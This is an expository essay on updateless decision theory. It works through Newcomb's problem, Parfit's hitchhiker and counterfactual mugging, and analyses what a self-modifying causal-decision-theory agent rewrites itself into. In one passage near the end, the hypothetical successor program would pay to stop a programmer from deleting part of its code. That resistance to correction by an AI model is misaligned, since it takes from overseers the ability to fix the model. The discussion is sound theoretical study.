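# Acting on commitments an agent never made: how far back an updateless agent should reach

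## Problems in which an earlier commitment would have paid

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose, given what it wants and believes. The usual measure of an option is its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $4 = $3. In the problems below, dollars stand for utility, so a dollar counts the same however many the agent already has.

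Decision theorists mostly accept that sum. They disagree about which probabilities to put into it when the agent's own act carries information about the world. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, given what it now believes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, which is to say the one with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's doing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two rules like this:

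- CDT: choose the act d that maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- EDT: choose the act d that maximises E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

Here U is utility, D is the decision, o is whatever the agent has observed, and "do" marks an intervention. The CDT agent imagines setting its act independently of the earlier causes that would normally produce it, so only the effects of the act vary. The EDT agent treats its act as evidence like any other, which can bear on the past as well as the future.

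Both rules contain the observation o. An agent that updates revises its probabilities on what it has seen and then chooses by the revised ones. This is usually the obvious way to decide, but an agent that always does it sometimes does worse than one that has made a commitment. A commitment is an arrangement, made in advance, that fixes what the agent will later do, such as a contract with a penalty clause. A program that can edit itself can commit more thoroughly by rewriting the procedure by which it will decide.

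### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent, put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and left. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

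If the EDT agent learned that it had taken one box, it would expect a 99% chance of the million, worth $990,000. Two-boxing would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes, and it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

The CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or already empty. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. The agent therefore two-boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

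Which of the two theories is right remains open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and argues for taking both boxes in any version that someone could stage with present technology. He adds that the theories conflict only if the agent has time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. Resolving to take one box is therefore worth a great deal before the prediction, but has no causal effect on the boxes' contents afterwards.

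A CDT agent can see this too. Suppose that on the day before the examination somebody offers it a contract binding it to one-box. Signing would affect what the predictor finds, and therefore what goes into the box. By purely causal reasoning, signing raises the agent's expected takings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

Such offers also help distinguish these problems from ones that only look similar. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would readily sign a contract to one-box but would turn down a contract never to smoke. A commitment influences what the predictor does but not whether the agent has the lesion.

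Believing that one should be committed to one-boxing is also different from reasoning evidentially. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz reports finding, while teaching undergraduates, that few of the one-boxers in the class followed EDT. Many of them agreed that their reasoning would have them take one box even if both boxes were transparent and they could see the million. An EDT agent takes both in that case, because it can already see the million and its choice gives no further evidence about it. In this transparent version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent therefore does as badly as a CDT agent, and both would gladly have bound themselves beforehand.

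### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in the 1980s, without boxes or a mysterious predictor. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He promises a reward to the only other driver around, but he can pay it only once they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for himself. The driver can tell that he would have no reason to pay once home, and leaves him there.

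Later writers added figures to the problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

After the rescue, the agent stands in front of the cash machine. If it follows CDT, it notes that nothing it does now can put it back in the desert, so paying would only lose it $1,000. If it follows EDT, it already knows that it is in town, so paying would be no further evidence that the driver rescued it, only that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents refuse to pay. Both also know in the desert that they would refuse, and this shows in their faces when the driver asks.

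In the desert, before the driver has looked at the agent, the calculation instead favors paying. An agent that will pay can expect 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. An agent that will refuse can expect 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000. A binding promise is worth $979,010 to either of them, and both would make one if they could.

Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives a reason to take this case more seriously than Newcomb's problem. The driver has an ordinary motive, since she wants her money and would rather not go to small claims court to get it. With these payoffs, a commitment to pay is also worth having even if she reads faces only slightly better than chance.

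It is less clear what this implies for the agent once he is in town. On the theory of self-interest that Parfit examined, it is rational for the stranded man to make himself trustworthy if he can, but still irrational for him to hand over the money afterwards. The best disposition therefore does not lead to the best act, though Parfit did not think the theory failed on its own terms as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares find this mismatch unacceptable. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it.

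### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker case, the agent that pays has received something for its money. *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post by Vladimir Nesov on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the agent that pays receives nothing. The stock figure Omega, a highly reliable and entirely honest predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and the question is whether the agent should pay.

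Take the position before the toss first. An agent that pays when asked loses $100 with probability one half and gains $10,000 with probability one half:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses to pay loses nothing on tails and gets nothing on heads, so its expected gain is $0, compared with $4,950 for an agent that would pay.

Now the agent learns that the coin landed tails. It updates, and the probability of heads falls from one half to zero:

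1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100

Refusing is still worth $0. The payoffs and the agent's attitude to money are the same as before, but a change in one probability has changed which option is better.

At this point CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because handing over $100 causes only the loss of $100. For the EDT agent, paying is excellent evidence about what Omega would have predicted, but that prediction could earn money only if the coin landed heads, and the agent knows it did not. Conditional on everything the agent has observed, paying indicates only that it will have $100 less. This is why EDT does not help the agent here, although it leads to the larger payoff in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

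Before the coin toss and Omega's prediction, both the CDT agent and the EDT agent would have committed to paying. Nesov describes how a person might do this by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refuse Omega. If the coin then lands tails, the signatory pays Omega because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. The CDT agent values the contract at about $4,950 because signing it causes Omega to predict payment. The EDT agent gives it the same value because signing is evidence that Omega will predict payment, and the coin could still land heads.

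Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't be paying to build a reputation. He also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't appeal to the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics and suppose that another version of itself is collecting the $10,000 in a branch where the coin fell differently. An agent that pays therefore loses money for the sake of $10,000 that nobody will ever receive.

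Readers disagreed immediately. One who meant to refuse pointed out that the coin had already landed and he had lost. Another asked him to imagine that he had won the toss, and that Omega told him it would have paid him $10,000 if it hadn't found that he would refuse to pay after losing. Anyone in that position would wish they had been disposed to pay, which explains why an agent would want that disposition before the toss. It less clearly gives an agent that knows the coin landed tails a reason to pay, since that agent could just as reasonably wish to be the sort that keeps its $100.

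The same problem can arise without Omega's powers. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent game in which no prediction is announced. The game is played only once. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small, while Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state what he believes.

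Suppose Bob understands how Alice reasons. If she shows her Low cards, she loses nothing when she draws Low. When she draws High and doesn't show it, Bob infers the card, states a probability of 1, and she loses $1. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only state a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing a card is better on average, yet an Alice who has just drawn a Low card can save 25 cents by showing it. The Low card corresponds to tails, because the secrecy she gives up by showing it would have helped her only if she had drawn High.

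### Choosing a policy

A policy specifies what an agent will do for each thing it might observe. The $4,950 is the expected value of a policy that includes "pay Omega if it asks after tails", whereas the −$100 is the expected value of the act of paying. To get the first figure without a contract, an agent can choose the policy that is best according to the probabilities it had before the observation, then do what that policy prescribes for what it observed. An agent that chooses this way is updateless.

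MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent needs both parts of the recipe. It must evaluate policies instead of single acts, and it must drop the term Obs = o from the formula. An agent that compared whole policies after conditioning on tails would still find that any policy of paying costs $100, so it would still refuse to pay.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and the best policy usually does. The agent carries an umbrella when the sky is dark because the best policy was to carry it under dark skies and leave it at home under clear ones. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it conditioned on all its observations, but an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always behave as if it selected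 policies. They trace the idea of choosing by policy to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and note a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham in 2010.

Wei Dai's version set off most of the later discussion. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August of the same year. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI that knows its own source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data as a string, and must return an output Y. The AI considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output. It counts the consequences wherever the world contains a computation of S on X, including inside a predictor that works out what S would do. The AI has preferences over a list of programs that might describe its world, and it returns the output with the highest expected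 utility across the list. It does not delete the programs that its observations rule out and then renormalise the rest.

Dai worked through Nesov's case as a short program in which Omega asks for money on heads instead of tails. The AI starts with $100. If it gives Omega the money when asked, it ends with $0 on heads and, if Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average, so the AI pays.

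In another of his examples, an AI must forecast the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best output at each step is the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an updating agent would say. So not updating makes no difference in an ordinary forecasting problem, but it matters when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

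The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and so did a repair. Dai's first version chose an output for the input in hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised procedure, in which the agent, before looking at any input, computes for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, and from then on answers any input X with f*(X).

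An agent built this way takes one box even when it can see the million, pays the driver in town, and gives Omega its $100, all without needing a contract. Some find these choices easier to accept when they are described differently. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the same choices as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a separate consideration added to decision theory.

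Under either description, the verdict depends on the agent's starting credences, the probabilities it uses to judge its policies. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this with No-mega, a second honest predictor, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is the better policy once p exceeds about one third. An updateless agent has to keep using p even after it meets Omega, whereas an agent that updated on the meeting would discard p as out of date. It therefore matters a good deal which moment the starting credences are taken from.

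### Commitments that come too late

These problems need not trouble an agent that can commit early enough, because it can sign a contract or rewrite itself and get the benefit. But Nesov designed his case to rule this out. His agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, and learns the result at the same time.

Four moments matter in such a case. The coin toss determines whether Omega will ask for money or hand it out. At the prediction, Omega examines the agent, or a copy of its code, and works out what it would do. At self-modification, the agent rewrites its own decision procedure, which is its first chance to bind itself for all later choices. At the choice, Omega asks for the $100. Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker problem involve no toss, and in the hitchhiker problem the rescue directly follows the driver's prediction.

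The choice comes last, but the other three events can happen in any order. The $4,950 calculation is easiest to defend when self-modification comes first. Suppose instead that an agent gains the ability to modify itself on Tuesday, but the coin landed on Monday, or the predictor copied the agent's code the year before, or the driver has already brought the agent into town. What should the agent do about events that happened before it could commit to anything?

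## What a causal agent turns itself into

Suppose a computer program that follows CDT gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7:00 a.m. It expects to meet predictors during the day and knows that some may already have read its code. The rewritten program is called its successor, or "son of CDT". The original program chooses the rewrite as it would make any other decision, so we can work out what the successor will do by asking which rewrite has the best causal effects, given what the original program believes at 7:00.

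### Filling in the table

The agent has the most freedom of choice if it can replace itself with a lookup table that lists one act for every input the agent could ever receive. As in Wei Dai's theory, an input includes all the agent's memories, so the table is a complete policy. No computer could store the table, but a short program could do the same work if it contained a description of the agent as it stood at 7:00 and, whenever an input arrived, calculated which act that agent would have entered in the table for that input.

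The CDT agent installs the table f that has the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ P(E | do(install f)) × U(E)

where P gives the agent's probabilities at 7:00 and E again ranges over the possible histories of the world. This looks much like the sum that an updateless agent computes. The difference lies in the "do". The agent treats the installation as an event that happens at 7:00, which can change the probability of later events only. Whatever had happened by 7:00 keeps the same probability under every table.

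An entry in the table can have effects through the successor, which may receive the input and perform the act, and through anyone who reads the table beforehand and responds to it. A CDT agent that decides at the last moment counts only the effects of the act, because anyone who was going to read the table has already done so. This is why the same agent, using the same rule, can enter an act at 7:00 that it would reject at noon.

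In Newcomb's problem with the 99% accurate predictor, suppose first that Omega reads the agent's code at 7:01. The agent has to fill in the entry for the input "two boxes, and Omega read your code at 7:01". Omega will read that entry a minute later, so it works like a binding contract signed before the prediction. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent enters one-boxing. This requires no unusual view of causation, because the entry comes before the prediction and affects whether the million is in the box.

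Now suppose that Omega read the code at 6:59. The usual CDT argument for taking both boxes then applies to the agent's choice of entry. If the agent's probability at 7:00 that the box is full is p, the one-boxing entry is worth p × $1,000,000 and the two-boxing entry is worth $1,000 more. The agent may well suspect that the box is empty, because Omega could have worked out at 6:59 what the agent would write at 7:00. But the agent believes that no entry can make the box more likely to be full, so this suspicion gives it no reason to write anything different.

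Under the finished table, the successor therefore takes one box if Omega read the code after 7:00, when the agent modified itself, and both boxes if Omega read it before then.

Sometimes the input will not show when Omega read the code, so the agent has to weigh both cases in a single entry. If q is the probability that Omega read the code after 7:00, one-boxing gains $979,000 with probability q and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − q, so it is the better entry whenever q exceeds 1 in 980. A successor that cannot tell when the code was read will therefore usually take one box, and the exception matters only when the successor has good evidence that the prediction is old.

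The clock time is a proxy for whether the predictor's information depends causally on the rewrite. If Omega makes its prediction at 7:01 from a backup saved at 6:58, the successor takes both boxes. It does the same if Omega is too far away for any signal from the rewrite to have arrived. Strangely, if two predictors reach identical forecasts, one by watching the successor's behavior and the other by calculating from the old backup, the successor one-boxes for the first and two-boxes for the second.

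A formal model of a simpler case gives the same answer. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under the contract, two-boxing gains $1,000 and loses $2,000, so even a CDT agent takes one box. The paper's CDT agent buys the contract only if the offer comes before the prediction, and its evidential agents don't buy it because they would take one box anyway. An agent that can rewrite itself for free can commit to one-boxing without the contract.

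Everitt and colleagues also prove that a CDT agent has the same expectations about what it will observe next whether it chooses a complete policy or one act at a time. Intervening on its future acts gives it no evidence about hidden facts, such as the contents of a box. Choosing a whole table of acts therefore doesn't let the agent influence a box that Omega has already filled. The table helps only with what happens after the agent installs it.

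Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that a CDT agent able to modify itself at time t will turn itself into an agent that forever chooses what would have been best by causal reasoning at t. The new agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but still does badly in those that began earlier. The result also applies to Omega's coin toss. If Omega is going to read the table at 7:30 and toss its coin at 8:00, the entry "pay the $100 on tails" is worth $4,950 at 7:00, and the successor will pay. From 7:00 onwards, the successor is an updateless agent whose starting credences are those the CDT agent held at 7:00.

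### Common sense and the exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this successor in 2009, in an online argument about what self-modifying agents would become. He was defending his own timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's forecast. He wrote that a CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7:00 would adopt the timeless theory for every decision in which Omega saw its code after 7:00, and keep using causal reasoning for the rest.

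He did not think it sensible to stop there. "Common sense", he suggested, would lead the agent to conclude that causal reasoning had been a mistake and that the time of Omega's glimpse was irrelevant. It would seem a waste to invent a better theory and then take both boxes because Omega had looked five seconds too early. But a CDT agent cannot act on that thought. To ignore when Omega looked, it would have to count the million in the 6:59 box as a benefit of what it writes at 7:00, which CDT does not allow.

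Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) distinguishes problems by what determines the payoff. In some, the payoff depends only on the acts an agent has actually performed, and a causal decision theory (CDT) agent does as well as any agent can. In others, such as Newcomb's problem, the payoff also depends on what sort of choice the agent is going to make. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out what each sort of choice earns and then makes the one that earns most. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem without any preparation.

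Yudkowsky's causal agent, Reena, can make binding resolutions. If she knows that a Newcomb-like problem is coming but not which one, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in it. If she fears landing in the middle of one without warning, she can resolve to imitate Gloria in every such problem she ever encounters. This resolution contains no date. The two already agree on problems where only performed acts matter, so Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself into Gloria completely.

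This goes further than the argument supports. Yudkowsky has Reena look ahead to predictors who have yet to move, and her resolution does cause them to treat her better. But it also covers any predictor who has already moved. The calculation at 6:59 applies there, and a resolution with an exception for that case is worth $1,000 more to her, so if Reena really is a causal agent, she stops short of becoming Gloria.

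Other passages in the paper fit the dated successor better. The abstract claims only that a causal agent would imitate a timeless one on "a large class of problems". Yudkowsky also considers a patch that adds "take one box in Newcomb's problem" to an otherwise causal program. He says the agent would prefer the patched program to its present one but might prefer some third program to both, and Son of CDT fits the description of that third program.

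The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent cares only about outcomes. Yudkowsky allows for a causal agent so proud of its way of thinking that no sum of money would persuade it to change, and such an agent would not write a successor. The second is that predictors respond to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. If a predictor paid only agents that chose their boxes in alphabetical order by alphabetising the labels, the agent would have a reason to install a program that alphabetises, because a lookup table that made the same choices would not earn the payment.

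There is no general proof either. Yudkowsky remarked in 2010 that he had never seen a formal method for comparing the expected utility of whole decision procedures, so one could show the preference for a new procedure only in particular problems. The two Newcomb calculations each address a particular problem and are simple enough to leave little doubt. Soares and Fallenstein's general rule rests on an informal argument, and any difficulty in saying which events a rewrite causes is also a difficulty for the rule.

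### Would the agent really write it?

Some readers of the 2009 argument thought that the successor should not include the exception. They pointed out that at 7:00 the agent is choosing a program, not boxes. Omega is an excellent predictor, so at 6:59 it will have foreseen both the rewrite and the later choice. If the agent is going to adopt a plain one-boxing program at 7:00, Omega will already have filled the box. These readers saw no reason why even a causal agent would spoil this by adding an exception for old predictions.

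The reply is that the agent compares programs as it compares acts, by asking what each would cause. Adding the clause at 7:00 causes a gain of $1,000 if the agent later meets a 6:59 prediction, and it causes no loss, because Omega has already made that prediction. Omega did foresee which program the agent would write, but a CDT agent gives that fact no weight when choosing a program, just as it ignores Omega's foresight when choosing boxes. An agent that gave weight to Omega's foresight about its program should also have given weight to Omega's foresight about its boxes, and it would then have taken one box without rewriting itself.

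This reply succeeds if the agent can write any program it likes, but the objection keeps some force if its options are narrower. Suppose it can only keep its old program or adopt a one-boxing program that someone else wrote, and can't change individual entries. If it expects one problem with an old prediction and one with a new, adopting the one-boxing program costs it $1,000 on the first and gains it $979,000 on the second. It will therefore adopt the program and take one box in both. The same could happen if writing the clause were expensive. In either case the agent accepts losing the exception, but it would still pay for the clause if the price were low enough.

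A rewriting agent also wouldn't avoid such a clause for being ugly, because it judges programs by their results. Yudkowsky gives an example with a far more specific clause. A superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes alphabetically, and the agent saves her by adding a rule that applies for a single hour on 3 July 2109.

A second objection is based on results. Imagine a CDT agent that wants only to produce paperclips. It can carry on as it is, hand control to a successor with the cutoff, or hand control to a successor that takes one box whenever anyone predicts its choice. Agents of the last kind end up with the most resources, and so with the most paperclips. If CDT means choosing whatever causes the most paperclips, surely the agent will build that last kind of successor.

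The premise about resources is correct. Suppose an agent faces one prediction made at 6:59 and another made at 7:01, each with the usual payoffs. An agent that Omega has always been able to recognise as a one-boxer can expect $1,980,000 in total. A CDT agent that writes the dated successor can expect $1,001,000, because Omega will very probably have foreseen the exception and left the box for the 6:59 prediction empty. A CDT agent that never rewrites itself can expect $22,000. The CDT agent can work this out too, and it would be glad to learn that Omega had always been able to recognise it as a one-boxer.

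By its own reasoning, the agent cannot change what is in the 6:59 box at 7:00, because the box is already full or empty when it starts to write its successor. Either way, installing the undated successor leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than installing the dated one. The second objection tacitly assumes that handing over control would make Omega predict again and refill the box to suit the new agent. If Omega did that, the prediction that counted would come after 7:00, and the dated successor would also take one box. It also doesn't matter whether the agent edits its own code or builds a separate machine and switches itself off, since both are acts with effects. The objection therefore fails.

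Son of CDT is the best program to run from 7:00 on if one counts only what running it causes, and some defenders of CDT define it as the best program in this sense. People who think that a choice can matter in other ways will not accept this as a reason to be content with son of CDT. The CDT agent's own rewrite cannot settle the disagreement, because the agent uses causal reasoning to choose the rewrite.

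### Predictors that run the agent

One kind of early prediction does remove the exception. Omega might predict the agent's choice by simulating the agent in enough detail that the simulated copy cannot tell it is a copy. An agent facing the boxes then has to consider that it may be inside that simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explains that one-boxing inside the simulation causes Omega to fill the real box, so it is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. Outside the simulation, it is worth $1,000 less. If the agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This reasoning is purely causal, but it requires an agent in the simulation to care about money that only the real one will collect.

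The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites itself. If Omega took the code at 6:59 and ran it forward, the simulated agent reached its own 7:00 and wrote a successor there. An agent about to write its successor therefore cannot be sure that it is not the simulated one. If it is, writing the one-boxing entry causes the box to be full. So an agent that puts the probability of being simulated above about 1 in 1,000 has a causal reason to leave the exception out for predictors of this kind.

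Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction of a human being would have to work like this, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. (He also finds that if the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, the chooser might do best to pick at random.) But many predictors could do well enough without simulating anyone. The predictors Neal considers realistic rely on statistical patterns in information about people, and a competent programmer can often tell what a piece of code will do by reading it. An agent facing such a predictor knows that it is the real agent, so the exception still applies. The 2024 paper gives an extreme example, in which the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent will then favour two-boxing at every later moment in its life, because rewriting itself can no longer affect the forecast.

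### The successor's own successors

The successor can rewrite itself as well, but the cutoff stays at the original rewrite. A successor that rewrites itself at 9:00 doesn't start treating everything before 9:00 as past. Arbital's *Son of CDT* calls the original rewrite a "magic moment" that every later descendant shares. Each descendant asks whether Omega's knowledge of it is causally downstream of the moment when the first CDT agent rewrote itself.

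To see why, suppose the successor will write another program at 9:00 that will face Newcomb's problem at 10:00. Omega may have read the original code at 6:59, or it may read the successor's code at 8:00 and predict from it what the successor will write at 9:00. The possible rules for the new program have the following values in these two cases, judged from 7:00, where p is again the probability that the 6:59 box is full.

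| Rule for the new program | Omega read the code at 6:59 | Omega reads the code at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Cutoff at 7:00 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Cutoff at 9:00 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

Moving the cutoff forward to 9:00 would cost $979,000 if Omega read the code at 8:00. Abolishing the cutoff would cost $1,000 if Omega read it at 6:59. The successor therefore keeps the cutoff it received when it rewrites itself. A CDT agent that gained the power to rewrite itself only at 9:00 would choose the third row, because the 8:00 reading would already be over. The successor does not, because its table already contained an entry for what to write at 9:00 when Omega read the code at 8:00.

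The same reasoning shows that the successor has no reason to change. Suppose that switching to another table at 9:00 would score higher by the 7:00 calculation. Then at 7:00 the agent could have installed a table that matched the successor until 9:00 and the other table from then on. That combined table would have scored higher than the one the agent installed, which is impossible because the agent installed the table with the highest score. News that arrives between 7:00 and 9:00 makes no difference, since the table has an entry for each thing the successor might learn. The argument assumes that the agent calculated correctly at 7:00 and that nobody is offering a reward for switching itself.

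Plain CDT is unstable because the standard by which it judges acts changes over time. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in what the agent is optimising for. Its preferences stay the same, but at each moment it judges acts by their effects from that moment on, so the agent at 7:00 and the agent at 9:00 can disagree about what to do at 9:00. The 7:00 agent prevents this disagreement by rewriting itself. (Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT agents are unstable for similar reasons.) Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT advises its followers to abandon it as soon as they can. That objection doesn't apply to the successor that the agent rewrites itself into, although this alone does not show that the successor chooses well.

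This stability also makes the exception hard to remove from outside. If the successor were certain to face a 6:59 prediction, it would pay up to $1,000 to stop a programmer from deleting the exception. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case that begins when someone obtains the agent's original code. They calculate that a CDT agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid a patch that would have protected it.

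## Predictions and coin tosses that came before the change

Son of CDT's exception depends only on when Omega got its information about the agent. The timing of more events matters in Omega's coin game than in Newcomb's problem, and an agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 can be too late in three ways: the coin may already have landed, Omega may already have predicted whether the agent would hand over $100, or the agent may already have learned how the coin landed.

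These three events affect the rewrite differently, though they are easy to confuse because in Nesov's story all of them have happened by the time anyone thinks about paying. If the coin has landed but the agent knows nothing about the result, the agent still assigns heads a probability of one half. Once Omega has made its prediction, the rewrite can no longer cause that prediction, though it may still be evidence about it. Once the agent has learned the result, its probabilities have changed.

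Three agents show the differences. The first is son of CDT. The second is son of EDT, the successor that an EDT agent would install at 7:00. The EDT agent chooses the table f whose installation would be the best news, so it maximises

EU(f) = Σ P(E | install f) × U(E)

This is the CDT agent's sum without the "do". P again stands for the agent's probabilities at 7:00, so both parents use everything they know by then.

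The third agent is retroactively updateless. It acts on the policy it would have committed to at some earlier time, although it could not or did not commit then. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent like this in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It sees the million, realises that it would have liked to commit to leaving the $1,000 behind, and leaves it behind as though it had made that commitment. With a 99% accurate predictor, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the last term is the $1,000 it is free to take if the other box is empty. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000.

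In the cases below, the retroactively updateless agent imagines committing itself at 6:00, when it already existed but Omega had neither tossed the coin nor looked at the agent. A commitment to pay is then worth $4,950 under both CDT and EDT, so it doesn't matter which of the two the agent would have used. The cases also share three assumptions: Omega almost never errs, even about agents that rewrite themselves; the agent knows it is not inside a simulation; and Omega gives the relevant dates when it asks for the money. The figures are conditional on the game taking place. An agent that thinks the game unlikely would multiply them all by the same small probability and write the same entry.

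### When only the coin has landed

When Omega reads the agent's code at 7:30 and tosses the coin at 8:00, son of EDT and son of CDT both pay because the paying entry was worth $4,950 at 7:00. The retroactively updateless agent also pays, because the commitment it imagines making at 6:00 has the same value.

Suppose the toss happens at 6:30 instead, and the prediction stays at 7:30. What the agent writes at 7:00 can't affect how the coin landed, but it couldn't have affected the 8:00 toss either. If the coin landed heads, the paying entry will lead Omega to predict payment and hand over $10,000. If it landed tails, the entry will cost $100. The agent doesn't know which, so the entry is still worth $4,950. The CDT agent installs it because it will cause Omega to make a favorable prediction, and the EDT agent because it is evidence that Omega will. A toss that came before the change therefore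 makes no difference to either successor, as long as the parent knew nothing about the result.

It also doesn't matter if the agent first hears of the game at noon. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), describes the rewrite as a commitment about commitments. The agent resolves always to act as it would have wanted to bind itself, had it known about the problem when it made the resolution. A complete table carries out this resolution because it has an entry even for a game the agent has never heard of. When Omega announces at noon that the coin landed tails at 6:30, the successor learns about the game and the loss together, much as Nesov's agent does. It still pays, because the entry was written when the coin could have landed either way.

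### When Omega has already made its prediction

Suppose next that Omega tossed the coin at 6:30 and read the agent's code at 6:45, and that at 7:00 the agent knows neither the result nor the prediction. Let p be the CDT agent's probability that Omega predicted payment. The two possible entries have these values:

- Pay: 0.5 × p × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = p × $5,000 − $50
- Refuse: 0.5 × p × $10,000 = p × $5,000

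The paying entry is worth $50 less whatever p is, so the CDT agent writes "refuse". The $50 is the expected loss from an even chance of losing $100, and by causal reasoning no gain offsets it, because no entry can change what Omega concluded at 6:45.

The EDT agent doesn't hold p fixed. Omega predicts well enough to have foreseen the rewrite, so installing the paying entry is excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment, and installing the refusing entry is equally good evidence that it predicted refusal. The paying entry is therefore worth $4,950 and the refusing entry about $0, the same as if Omega had not yet made its prediction. The EDT agent installs the paying entry, and its successor pays.

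Stastny draws the same distinction for an agent that went updateless some time ago. Omega approaches the agent now but says it made its prediction before the change. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because going updateless can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT can still decide to pay, because going updateless was evidence about what Omega had predicted.

The toss could also come last, with a prediction at 6:45 and a coin that lands at 8:00. The calculation is the same, so son of CDT would refuse even though the coin had not been tossed when the agent rewrote itself. Its decision depends on when the prediction was made.

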